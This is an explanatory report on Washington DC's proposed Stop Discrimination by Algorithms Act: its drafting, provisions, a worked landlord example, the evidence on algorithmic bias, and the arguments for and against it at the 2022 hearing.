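# The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act in Washington, DC

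## What was the bill, and why did DC's attorney general propose it?

The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (SDAA) was a proposed law for Washington, DC, that would have prohibited companies and other organisations from using automated decision systems in ways that discriminate. Karl Racine, then the District's attorney general, sent it to the DC Council, the city's legislature, in December 2021. The bill covered credit, education, employment, housing, insurance and "public accommodations", a legal term for businesses and services open to the public, which Racine took to include health care. Organisations would also have had to notify the people they judged using these systems, audit the systems every year and report the results to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia (OAG).

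The bill never became law. It had one hearing, in September 2022, and no vote. A second version was introduced in February 2023 but went no further, according to the legislative database LegiScan (*Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2023*, 2023).

### How a District bill becomes law

In a 2010 referendum, 76 per cent of voters chose to have an attorney general who works independently of the mayor and the Council, as OAG recounts in *In Testimony, AG Racine Highlights Importance of Continued Independence*. Racine was the first person elected to the post. Only Council members can introduce bills, but independent agencies may send a draft to the Council's chairman, who introduces it for them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *District of Columbia Local Lawmaking and Congressional Authority* (2026). Phil Mendelson, the chairman, introduced the SDAA this way, "at the request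 of the Attorney General", so his name on the bill does not necessarily mean he supported it.

The chairman then refers the bill to a committee. According to the D.C. Council's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, the committee doesn't have to consider the bill, and a bill it doesn't take up dies when the two-year Council Period ends. If the committee does take up the bill, it normally holds a hearing, makes any changes it wants and votes on whether to send the bill to the full thirteen-member Council. The Council must pass the bill twice, with about two weeks between the votes. The mayor then has ten days to sign it, veto it or let it through unsigned, and two-thirds of the Council can override a veto. After that, most bills wait 30 days, not counting weekends, holidays and long recesses, while Congress decides whether to block them. The SDAA got as far as the committee hearing.

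### What District law already prohibited

The bill would have built on the DC Human Rights Act of 1977, the District's general anti-discrimination law, which covers housing, employment, education and public accommodations. When Racine proposed the SDAA, the Act protected 21 traits, including race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity. The list has since grown, and the DC Office of Human Rights' *23 Protected Traits Under the Human Rights Act* (2023) includes homeless status and a sealed eviction record.

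The Act covers both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group because of a practice that appears neutral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landlord's software rejects everyone with a credit score below 650, and that 100 Black and 100 white people apply. If 40 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants score below 650, the software rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. This can happen without anyone entering race into the software or intending harm.

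Under the D.C. Code's *§ 2–1402.68. Effects clause*, a practice that has "the effect or consequence" of violating the Act is itself an unlawful discriminatory practice. A business that did not intend to discriminate can defend such a practice by proving "business necessity". Under the D.C. Code's *§ 2–1401.03. Exceptions*, the business must prove that it could not operate without the exception, and it cannot justify the exception by higher costs, efficiency, customers' preferences, or a comparison between one group and another. The defence does not apply to residential real estate transactions, so the landlord in the example could not use it.

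So a biased algorithm could already break District law. The bill as introduced repeated the effects clause almost word for word and kept the Act's exceptions. Racine described this part of the bill as a clarification that would explicitly name automated decisions and targeted advertising. His main argument for new legislation was that almost nobody could discover a violation.

### Racine's argument

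In *AG Racine Testimony on Bill 24-558*, prepared for the hearing on 22 September 2022, Racine began by explaining how these systems work. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new people. If the records reflect discrimination, or if the designers have overlooked something, the model can repeat the bias across every decision it makes. Cynthia Khoo of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, which helped draft the bill, told the local news site DCist that the main problem is data such as postal codes and credit scores, which reflect earlier discrimination. A model that uses such data can repeat that discrimination even if race is deleted from its inputs.

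Racine added that people often cannot tell that an algorithm judged them. A tenant may be turned down with nothing more than a form letter. Even a tenant who suspects bias will probably lack the technical knowledge and access to the system needed to prove it.

Companies could look for bias themselves, but Racine argued that they have little reason to. Those that design or use an algorithm do not always know which factors drive its decisions, and no general rule required them to test for bias. An effects clause may even discourage testing, since a company that finds a disparity has produced evidence against itself. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, supported the bill on similar grounds. In a statement published with OAG's announcement, she said that companies push out employees who try to look for bias.

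Civil rights enforcement that relies on complaints fails under these conditions, because people who have been discriminated against do not know it and the companies that could find out have not checked. Racine called it a "near-impossible task" for residents to fight such discrimination one instance at a time. He proposed requiring companies to check for discrimination themselves and report what they found to OAG.

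The claim about incentives is the most open to dispute. Route Fifty's *A Proposal to Block Companies From Using Biased Algorithms* (2021) reports that, in the same week as the announcement, more than a dozen large companies said through a group called the Data & Trust Alliance that they would adopt safeguards against bias in software for recruiting, pay and other workforce decisions. Racine also acknowledged that some businesses his office had consulted were already auditing their algorithms. But the Alliance's safeguards were voluntary and covered only employment, so they would not have protected tenants or patients. The example does not refute Racine's narrower point that many companies will not test their algorithms unless the law makes all of them do it, though he did not say how many already did.

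### The evidence in 2021 and 2022

The strongest evidence Racine cited came from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

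Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the extra help. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a program without this gap by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

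The program did not use race as an input. It was biased because its makers had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues give several possible reasons, including barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were. Comparing the forecasts with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because at the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

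Human review did little to help. Doctors had a say in who joined the scheme, but 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection within each band of scores.

When the researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. This largely addresses the concern that one hospital might be a special case. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

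This is a nearly ideal case for Racine's argument. Patients could not have detected the fault, and the manufacturer had not found it either, although it was willing to help once outsiders showed it the numbers. Those outsiders needed access that researchers seldom get. The fault was also fairly simple to repair, which favours a duty to test. Later work suggests that the tests need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could identify the less biased prediction target in this kind of data from a sample of 1,024 patients, although its developers knew in advance which fault they were looking for.

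Racine's other examples are weaker and illustrate several different problems. He said advertisers on Facebook had targeted housing advertisements by race, religion, sex and family status. The federal housing department had raised this in 2018, and the Justice Department reached a settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022, while the bill was pending. An advertiser who picks an audience by race is using a new tool for an old kind of discrimination, but bias can also arise in how the platform itself delivers an advertisement. DCist cited a finding by the research group AlgorithmWatch that Facebook showed one advertisement for a truck driver's job ten times as often to men as to women.

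Amazon's experimental hiring software marked down résumés that contained the word "women" and candidates from all-women's colleges. This is a clear example of a model learning a past pattern, but it fits Racine's claim about incentives less well because, by his own account, Amazon found the fault itself.

Tenant screening can go wrong through mistaken identity as much as through learned bias. Racine said that nine out of ten American landlords received automated reports on applicants, and that these could include criminal or eviction records belonging to someone with a similar name. Latino applicants face more such errors because they share fewer surnames. Some reports recommended "accept" or "deny" with little explanation. Racine could cite a District example of this, his office's 2020 lawsuit against the landlord Daro Realty.

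Racine also cited lending, where the evidence was more disputed. Together, the examples made a good case that the problem existed in the United States, but they did not measure it in the District, and he gave no estimate of how many residents it affected. For most of the examples, he cited newspaper articles and advocacy reports. The health-care study was the only peer-reviewed research he cited directly.

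### Drafting, and the claim to be first

OAG developed the bill over several years. Racine said the office consulted civil rights and technology experts, including some at Georgetown Law, as well as federal lawmakers and regulators and business representatives. Route Fifty reports that Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, also contributed.

Racine described two concessions to the companies. A business that had already submitted a bias audit to another government body could send OAG that audit in place of a new report, adding whatever was missing. The bill would also apply only to organisations with at least $15 million in annual revenue or with data on a significant number of District residents, which he said would spare most small businesses. The bill's text was slightly broader than he described, since it also covered some data brokers, and all vendors that made such decisions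 for others, whatever their size. The concessions did not win over the business witnesses at the hearing, whom Racine accused of defending the status quo.

Racine's letter sending the bill to Mendelson is dated 8 December 2021 in the copy on OAG's website (Racine, 2021) and 9 December in the copy attached to the introduced bill (Racine, 2021). The public announcement came on 9 December. That week, the National Association of Attorneys General, of which Racine was president, held a meeting in Washington largely about harmful algorithms. Smoyer and Gibboni (2021), in *New D.C. legislation signals strong state AG position on harmful algorithms*, read the bill as a signal to attorneys general elsewhere that they could act on harmful algorithms without waiting for the federal government.

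OAG's announcement, *AG Racine Introduces Legislation to Stop Discrimination In Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2021), called the SDAA the first comprehensive bill of its type in the country. That claim depends largely on the word "comprehensive", because Racine's own testimony lists several earlier or simultaneous measures. Colorado had enacted a law in 2021 on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. New York City's measure on automated hiring tools, which he dated to 11 December 2021, had been before its council since 2020. A 2020 bill in Washington State covered profiling by artificial intelligence, and a 2021 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, covered online platforms.

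The SDAA would have applied one set of rules to employers, landlords, lenders, insurers, schools and hospitals. On Racine's list, the Colorado and New York measures each covered a single field, and the congressional bill covered a single kind of company. OAG's more careful wording is consistent with that list. DCist overstated the bill's novelty by calling it a "first-in-the-nation bill" to ban algorithmic discrimination, since Colorado already had a statute for one industry.

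## What would the bill have required, and of whom?

The version introduced in December 2021, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021), has ten sections. Sections 3 to 5 set out who must comply, what they must not do and what they must require of their vendors. Sections 6 and 7 list what they must tell applicants and the Office of the Attorney General (OAG), and section 8 covers enforcement.

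In a hypothetical example, a landlord with average annual receipts of $20 million buys a score for each applicant from a software vendor, whose machine-learning model predicts how likely the applicant is to fall behind on rent. The landlord rejects everyone who scores below a cut-off. In one year 400 people apply, 200 from each of two racial groups. The landlord approves 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so it rejects 80 people from the first and 120 from the second, 200 in total.

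### Which decisions and which organisations

The bill applied to two kinds of decision, provided they were based "in whole or in significant part" on machine learning, artificial intelligence "or similar techniques". An "algorithmic eligibility determination" is a decision about whether a person is eligible for an "important life opportunity", the bill's term for credit, housing and the other four fields it covered. The tenant score leads to this kind of decision. An "algorithmic information availability determination" is a decision about who receives advertising, marketing or offers for such an opportunity. An example is when the landlord pays a social network to advertise its apartments and the network's software picks which users see the advertisement.

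The drafters defined none of those last terms, and readers disagreed about what they covered. EPIC's *Testimony on The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (D.C.)* (2022), from a privacy research group that supported the bill, praised the definition as "expansive" and argued that it should cover simple tools. AFC's *Comment Letter on DC's Stop Discrimination by Algorithm Act of 2021* (2022), from a financial technology association, read the same words as excluding systems that use other analytical techniques. The difference matters to tenants because, as Paul, Duarte and Janardan pointed out in *Testimony on DC's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021*, tenant-screening companies often use basic name matching to link eviction and criminal records to applicants. If the vendor in the example did only that and then applied a checklist, the landlord could argue that the bill did not cover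 its decisions. Yet mistaken name matches were among Racine's reasons for proposing the bill.

The bill borrowed the broad term "public accommodation" from the DC Human Rights Act. The current definition, in the D.C. Code's *§ 2–1401.02. Definitions*, covers anyone who provides goods or services to a person in the District, even free of charge or without physical premises. Its examples include hospitals, banks, bowling alleys and ice cream parlours. An online shop whose software refused a customer's order might therefore have made a decision about an important life opportunity under the bill.

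An organisation that made such decisions, or relied on a vendor's, was a "covered entity" if it met any one of four criteria:

- It held personal information on more than 25,000 District residents.
- Its gross receipts averaged more than $15 million a year over three years.
- It was a data broker or similar business that earned at least half its revenue from personal information, some of it about a District resident who was neither its customer nor its employee.
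- It was a "service provider", meaning a vendor that made either kind of decision for someone else.

The landlord meets the second criterion. The vendor meets the fourth regardless of its size, so it would have had its own duties. If the landlord took in only $10 million and held few records, the bill would still have covered the vendor but not the landlord.

Racine said his office set the $15 million figure with the District's definition of a small business in mind. That definition varies by industry, from $5 million to $300 million, with a median of about $19 million, so some officially small businesses would have had to comply. The 25,000-resident criterion could have covered even smaller businesses. Personal information included anything that someone could reasonably link to a person, household or device. Sayin (2022), in *Testimony on the Stop Discrimination with Algorithms Act of 2021*,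 noted that this covered the internet addresses that websites collect automatically.

Sayin, who directs the D.C. Policy Center, a local think tank, also estimated that the receipts criterion would force more than 1,000 establishments in the District to file reports or notify their users. Her figure is better read as an upper limit for District establishments under this criterion, because she counted businesses by their receipts. A restaurant above the threshold, for example, would have had no duties unless it also used algorithms for one of the two kinds of decision, and nobody estimated how many of these businesses did.

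The bill had no exemption for banks and insurers, although other agencies already regulate them. In *Bill 24-558, the "Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021"*, Woods (2022) asked for one on behalf of the District's insurance and banking department. It is less clear whether the bill covered government agencies. The Human Rights Act's definition of "person" expressly includes them, but the SDAA's list of organisations does not mention them and ends with general words such as "legal entity". Paul and colleagues described a District system in which a nurse asks Medicaid applicants 286 questions and software uses a small subset of the answers to decide whether they get care at home, and for how many hours. They wanted the Council to deal with such systems "in the SDAA or other legislation".

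### The ban on discrimination

Section 4 prohibited a covered entity from making either kind of decision on the basis of ten actual or perceived traits: race, colour, national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, source of income and familial status. The ban applied where the decision segregated people, discriminated against them or otherwise made important life opportunities unavailable to them. A second paragraph, modelled on the Human Rights Act's effects clause, extended the ban to any practice with "the effect or consequence" of violating the first, so a landlord could violate the ban without knowing any applicant's race.

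The traits covered by the bill's ban do not match those in its findings or audit section. In the findings, the drafters named age and credit information among the traits through which algorithms can amplify discrimination, but they left both out of the ban. They also left out genetic information but included it in the audit section, so companies would have had to look for a disparity that the SDAA did not prohibit. All three traits appear in the Human Rights Act's employment rules, in the D.C. Code's *§ 2–1402.11. Prohibitions*. If a hiring program rejected someone for being too old, that person could still have sued under that Act but could not have used the SDAA's remedies for discrimination, and the employer would not have had to test for age discrimination.

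The SDAA would have gone further than existing law by applying all ten traits to every field, including hiring. The Human Rights Act's employment rules do not cover familial status or source of income, so Racine's description of the ban as a clarification of existing law is not quite right.

The bill had two exemptions. One allowed companies to use personal information as part of an affirmative action plan adopted under District or federal law. The other kept the exceptions in the Human Rights Act, which include the defence of business necessity and let religious and political organisations favour their own members in some circumstances.

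That defence applies once someone has shown that a practice has a discriminatory effect. An employer with the same 60 and 40 per cent rates could try to use it, but the landlord could not, because the D.C. Code excludes residential real estate. The landlord would have to argue that the gap did not amount to an unlawful effect, or change the score or the cut-off.

### Vendors, notices and rejected applicants

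Section 5 would have required the landlord to have a written agreement obliging the vendor to maintain measures "reasonably designed" to ensure that the vendor complied. In *District of Columbia B24-0558* (2022), the American Bankers Association and eight other trade associations described a case where the customer cannot dictate such terms. Mortgage lenders in Federal Housing Administration programmes use a scoring algorithm that the federal government built and maintains, and no lender can make a federal agency sign such a contract. The bill had no exception for this. The Human Rights Act provides that it does not override federal rules, but that provision may not have helped, because the SDAA preserved that Act's exceptions only as exceptions to the ban in section 4.

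Section 6 required a general notice about how the company used personal information in its decisions. The landlord would have had to state:

- what information it collected, inferred and kept, from which sources and for how long;
- whether it shared the information with vendors in exchange for anything of value, and those vendors' names;
- briefly, how the information related to its decisions;
- what rights people had under the law.

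The notice had to be "clear, concise, and complete" and fit on one printed page, which would have been difficult for a company with many data sources and vendors. The landlord had to provide it in English and every other language spoken by at least 500 people in the District, display it online and at its premises, and update it within 30 days of a relevant change.

The landlord would also have had to send the notice to each person before first deciding whether to show that person advertising or offers. A clear link on the company's home page would have counted as sending it. The landlord could not have used an applicant's information to decide on eligibility without giving notice. The landlord and the vendor could have agreed in their contract that one of them would notify applicants on behalf of both.

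The bill would have required a second disclosure, sent individually to anyone who faced an "adverse action" based even partly on an eligibility determination. Adverse actions included outright refusals and worse terms, such as a higher security deposit. In the example, all 200 rejected applicants would have received the disclosure, not only the 120 from the group with the lower approval rate. Castro (2022) observed in *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities* that the duty did not depend on whether a protected trait had played any part. He thought a credit card company would have to send the disclosure after blocking a charge that looked fraudulent.

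The disclosure would have had to give the company's contact details and "the factors the determination depended on". It would also have had to explain that the applicant could see the personal information used, submit corrections and, after doing so, ask for a "reasoned reevaluation" by a human. For example, an applicant whose low score came from the eviction record of someone with a similar name could have corrected the record and had a person reconsider her application. But if her record was accurate and the low score reflected a biased model, she would have had nothing to correct and so could not have asked for a human decision.

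These rights were rather weak as written. The bill would have required companies to tell people that they "may" see and correct their data, but no separate provision gave people the right to do so or set a deadline for the company's reply. It also would not have required companies to rank the factors or say how much each one counted. An applicant could receive the list "credit history, rental history, income" and still not know why the landlord had turned her down.

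### The yearly audit and report

Racine argued that companies should look for discrimination themselves, and Section 7 contained most of the bill's requirements that they do so. Every year, a covered entity would have had to determine whether its decisions violated the ban and analyse the risk of disparate impact for the ten traits and genetic information. It would also have had to assess the impact of existing systems every year and of new systems before putting them into use. The section would have required it to "identify and implement reasonable measures" against any risk of unlawful disparate impact that it found.

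For each eligibility determination, the company would have had to keep an audit trail for at least five years, recording the data used and its source, the algorithm, the training data, any tests for differences between groups, and the final decision. The landlord in the example would have needed 400 such records for the year. The requirement did not cover advertising decisions, which would have made it harder to determine later who had seen an advertisement.

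The company would have audited itself. It would have had to consult third parties, which the bill defined as people who had taken part in the decisions or knew a lot about them, such as the vendor. Such people can provide useful information but are poor independent judges. EPIC called the audits "internal" and asked the Council to require an independent auditor with enough access to do the work.

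In the example, the audit would start by comparing approval rates. The second group's rate is two-thirds of the first group's, a gap of 20 percentage points. The bill left open whether that gap was too large, because it set no ratio, percentage or test of statistical significance. With 200 applicants in each group, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance, but if the landlord had approved six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from the other, chance could easily explain the difference. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *Testimony Before the District of Columbia Committee on Government Operations and Facilities* (2022), from a civil rights organisation that supported the bill, pointed out that it gave no guidance on what analysis would be sufficient, who should conduct it or which remedies would be enough. In the organisation's experience of litigation, a statistical expert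 normally does this work.

The landlord might not be able to calculate the two rates, since it may not know its applicants' race. Paul and colleagues, who favoured testing, warned that many companies would have to collect or infer such data and would need safeguards, such as storing it separately and using it only to test for discrimination. The bill included no method for obtaining the data and no such safeguards. The vendor knew how its model worked, but Castro noted that vendors do not always know how a particular customer uses their product. This matters here because the disparity depends partly on where the landlord sets its cut-off.

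After the audit, the company would have had to send OAG a yearly report on a form OAG supplied. The ten required items included the training data, measures of accuracy, the results of impact assessments, any complaints, and an explanation of any exemption the company relied on. One of the most useful items was the algorithm's "optimization criteria", meaning what its designers had built it to predict or maximise. In the health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, this entry would have shown that the program predicted cost rather than illness. For the landlord, it might have shown that the vendor's model was trained to predict eviction filings instead of missed payments. Paul and colleagues report that landlords in Wards 7 and 8, where the District's evictions are concentrated, repeatedly file for eviction as a first resort to collect rent, so a model that predicts filings would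 partly be predicting how landlords behave.

The reporting requirement also had gaps. Racine told the Council in a letter that companies would report "any corrective actions", but none of the report's ten items expressly mentions them. The reports would go only to OAG, and the bill preserved the exemptions that protect trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The bill also created no register of covered entities, so, as the Washington Lawyers' Committee warned, OAG would have had great difficulty identifying companies that failed to report.

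Some problems look like drafting errors. Section 7 skipped from subsection (b) to subsection (d). The provision on fixing problems covered those found in "audits and impact assessments" but cited only the three paragraphs on audits and records, not the one on impact assessments. The bill did not specify what an impact assessment must contain, and EPIC asked whether it was meant to be the same document as the yearly report. OAG might not have been able to settle all this later, because its power to make rules under this section covered only "the reporting provisions".

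### Penalties and private lawsuits

OAG could sue in the District's Superior Court if it had reason to believe that someone had violated the law or intended to. It could subpoena documents and witnesses before suing, and ask the court for an injunction, damages, restitution or a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Under the bill's text, OAG would recover these penalties through a lawsuit, although the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, wrote that OAG would be able to "impose" them, and Sayin also understood the bill to let OAG issue them. The money would go to OAG's own litigation fund, as Sayin noted.

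Individuals could sue as well. For each violation, a court could award between $100 and $10,000, or the person's actual damages if those were greater. Plaintiffs in American courts often have to prove that a violation caused them a real injury, and the bill tried to remove this obstacle by declaring every violation an injury. An applicant who never received the required disclosure could have sued without proving that she would otherwise have got the apartment. In both kinds of case, the court could add punitive damages and legal fees. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor pointed out that companies would have had no grace period, since the law was to take effect as soon as it had passed congressional review and appeared in the D.C. Register.

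If the landlord lost in court and each of the 200 rejections counted as one violation, OAG could recover up to $2 million in civil penalties. If all 200 applicants also sued and won awards within the set range, they would receive between $20,000 and $2 million in total. The landlord would then owe between $20,000 and $4 million, before any punitive damages, legal fees or larger actual losses. The vendor could face separate claims for its own violations.

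The bill does not specify whether violations should be counted this way. Two hundred is the natural number if the landlord failed to send the individual disclosures, because it owed one to every rejected applicant. For discrimination, a court might count only the 120 rejections in the second group. It might even count only 40, because 80 people in that group would have been rejected at the first group's approval rate, though nobody could identify the other 40. A court might also treat the landlord's use of the score as a single violation, which would limit the civil penalty to $10,000. Or it might count several violations per person if the landlord discriminated against an applicant and also failed to send her the notice and the disclosure.

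## What did supporters and opponents argue?

The Council's Committee on Government Operations and Facilities held its hearing on the SDAA online on 22 September 2022, with Council member Robert White as chair. More written testimony followed in October.

Racine's allies were mostly civil rights and technology groups. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, urged the committee to pass the bill (EPIC, 2022). The Washington Lawyers' Committee, the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, and the Center for Democracy & Technology also supported it (CDT, *B24-558, the "Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021"*, 2022). Paul and colleagues at the research group Upturn called the bill a positive step but wanted it to go further.

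Business groups led the opposition. In *DC Chamber of Commerce Provides Testimony to the DC Council Committee*, Franco (2022) said it was "the wrong time" for the bill. In *B240558 Testimony CTEC*, Richards (2022), representing the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Council to wait for federal and international work on AI to finish. The nine credit trade associations and Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, also opposed the bill. AFC, the financial technology association, was more conciliatory and offered to help the committee revise the text.

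District officials disagreed about the bill. Woods, the insurance and banking commissioner, opposed it on behalf of Mayor Muriel Bowser. Diane Lewis chaired the board of the independent agency that runs the District's online health insurance market. In Lewis (2022), *Bill 24-0558, the "Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021"*, she asked for some clarifications but concluded that the need for the bill "is clear".

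The trade associations wrote in *District of Columbia B24-0558* that "like Commissioner Woods" they found the bill "unequivocally not a fit" for financial services. That phrase does not appear in her prepared testimony. Woods did say that the bill "goes too far", but she supported its intent and asked the Council to exempt the companies her department regulates, along with national banks and federal credit unions. With those exemptions, the bill would still have applied to landlords, employers and hospitals. The associations, by contrast, asked the Council not to move the bill forward at all.

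### Whether existing law was enough

Several opponents argued that discrimination by algorithm was already illegal. Castro told the committee that AI is not a "get-out-of-jail-free" card, and suggested clarifying the Human Rights Act instead of passing a separate law. The trade associations listed the federal laws that govern lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their credit reports and dispute errors. Credit applicants therefore already had much of what the SDAA's disclosure rules would have given them.

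Woods added that District law already prohibits several kinds of discrimination in insurance. That year, her department had begun reviewing whether car insurers' algorithms were unintentionally biased. The department could demand data from the insurers and had hired a firm that audits algorithms. The review is good evidence that a specialist regulator can test algorithms without a new law, but it covered only car insurance, and the department had no such authority over landlords or employers.

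Paul and colleagues identified two gaps in existing law, the first of which concerned vendors, the companies that sell screening tools. Civil rights laws clearly apply to employers, landlords and banks, but it is much less clear when they apply to the vendors that supply them. For example, the federal law on employment discrimination covers "employment agencies", but no guidance settled whether that term includes job platforms such as ZipRecruiter or LinkedIn. Vendors routinely deny responsibility by saying that their customers make the final decision. The SDAA would have imposed duties directly on vendors.

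The other gap was in what people could find out about how these decisions were made. Upturn's researchers completed online applications for 15 hourly jobs in the District at large employers such as Walmart, CVS and Starbucks. They could tell that they were taking personality tests, but not whether the employers ranked applicants by score or rejected everyone below a cut-off. In a Connecticut case, Carmen Arroyo's landlord refused to let her disabled son move in with her because a screening report showed a "disqualifying record". The property manager could not tell from the report what the record was.

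A lawsuit may not fill this gap, because courts can expect plaintiffs to have statistics before the case proceeds. Paul and colleagues note that courts have dismissed challenges to employers' background checks because the plaintiffs had only national figures, not figures for the applicants to that job. Usually only the employer or its vendor has the applicant figures.

Castro also objected to treating automated decisions differently from human ones. He argued that if people deserve more notice of how organisations judge them, they deserve it when a human decides as well. Upturn's research suggests one reason to treat them differently, which is that large employers use standardised tests. An applicant who does not fit the personality a test is designed to select may fail it at one shop after another, whereas human managers would probably not all make the same mistake.

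The lenders' argument has weakened since 2022 because it relied heavily on federal agencies. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA against many lenders, published a rule that removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, from its regulation. The bureau's position is that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* called it a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

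Under the CFPB's new reading, a lender violates ECOA only if it intends to discriminate. A lender whose model unintentionally disadvantages Black applicants through an apparently neutral input would not break that law. The CFPB also narrowed its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), that ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. The SDAA's advertising rules would have covered similar conduct.

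The courts may still reverse the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026. This was the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The trade associations and AFC had also relied on Circular 2022-03, in which the CFPB told lenders that they must explain refusals even when a complex algorithm made the decision. That duty comes from ECOA and its regulation, not from the circular, and the 2026 rule did not change it. But an explanation of one person's refusal does not reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants. To challenge such a pattern, District residents now depend much more on the Human Rights Act, whose effects clause the federal changes do not alter.

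### Whether lenders' algorithms discriminated

The trade associations wrote that the hearing had produced no "specific examples of algorithmic discrimination by financial institutions", and that this was "not a coincidence". Racine had given an example in his testimony for the hearing, but he did not name a lender, so the associations could fairly complain that it lacked detail. He said that lending algorithms had calculated higher interest rates for borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions, and cited *Educational Redlining*, a 2020 report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group.

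In written testimony after the hearing, Paul and colleagues gave details of the Center's investigation of Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning. The Center found that Upstart's model penalised applicants according to the average SAT and ACT scores of the colleges they had attended. Scores on these standardised admissions tests are correlated with race and family income. After the investigation and an inquiry by several US senators, Upstart changed its model and accepted an independent monitor to test it for disparate impact.

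According to Paul and colleagues, Upstart said the Center's results were invalid because the company had changed its model during the investigation. This objection concerns which version the Center tested, not whether an earlier version used the colleges' average scores. Paul and colleagues add that companies often respond this way, and that outsiders cannot check the claim because they cannot see when or how a model changed. The SDAA's audit trail might have settled the dispute, since it would have recorded the algorithm behind each decision.

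The Upstart case is the kind of specific example the associations said was missing, but it does not prove that Upstart broke the law. A lender can try to justify an input that produces a disparity, and none of the testimony covered how well the colleges' test scores predicted repayment. One company's model also does not show how common the problem was. CDT described a more general mechanism, in which missed payments lower an applicant's score but on-time payments, such as rent, may not raise it. People whom lenders turned away in the past therefore struggle to show that they are now reliable. CDT gave no figures for the District.

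### Federal mortgage programmes

The lenders' most concrete objection concerned mortgages. At the hearing, the American Financial Services Association cited TOTAL, the government's scoring algorithm for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The trade associations said lenders have the same problem with software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and with systems for veterans' loans.

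Lenders could not have made the government sign a vendor agreement or hand over the details of training data and accuracy that the yearly report required. The associations warned that lenders might have to leave these programmes, which would mainly hurt buyers with low incomes or poor credit scores.

The lenders' claim that they had "no ability to audit" these systems was overstated, because a lender can compare its approval rates for different groups without seeing the software. Mortgage lenders are unusually well placed to do this because, as Paul and colleagues note, the law already requires them to collect demographic data and analyse their lending for disparities.

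It is also unclear whether the SDAA would have counted a federal agency as a vendor. Even if it did not, that would not have helped lenders in their dealings with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which are companies.

Racine, EPIC, CDT, Paul and colleagues, and the Washington Lawyers' Committee did not answer the objection in their testimony. Exempting scoring systems that federal programmes require would have resolved most of it, while still requiring lenders to audit their own models.

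### Small firms, fraud checks and simple tools

Franco warned that the bill could affect "the family-owned neighborhood dry cleaner" and the new restaurant, but said the DC Chamber of Commerce could not yet identify how. The Chamber said on a campaign page against the bill that it would apply even to sole proprietors.

A sole proprietor or a dry cleaner could have come under the bill, but few would have met any of its criteria. The threshold of 25,000 residents, for instance, is about one District resident in 28. Using an outside vendor would not by itself have brought a small business under the bill, although the Chamber suggested that it might. Such a business might still have paid more if its vendor had passed on the cost of complying.

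Richards argued that the burden would fall disproportionately on the District's 79,814 small businesses, but he did not estimate how many the bill would cover. Sayin's count of establishments above the receipts threshold equals about one for every 80 small businesses.

Sayin gave a better example of a retailer that has an online shop and uses a vendor's software to screen applicants for sales jobs. The retailer could fall under the bill because of visits to its website, and it would then have to send a disclosure to every applicant it rejected. The number of website visitors is an odd test of whether a shop should have to check its hiring software. Still, this retailer does use an algorithm to reject job applicants, which is what Racine wanted to regulate.

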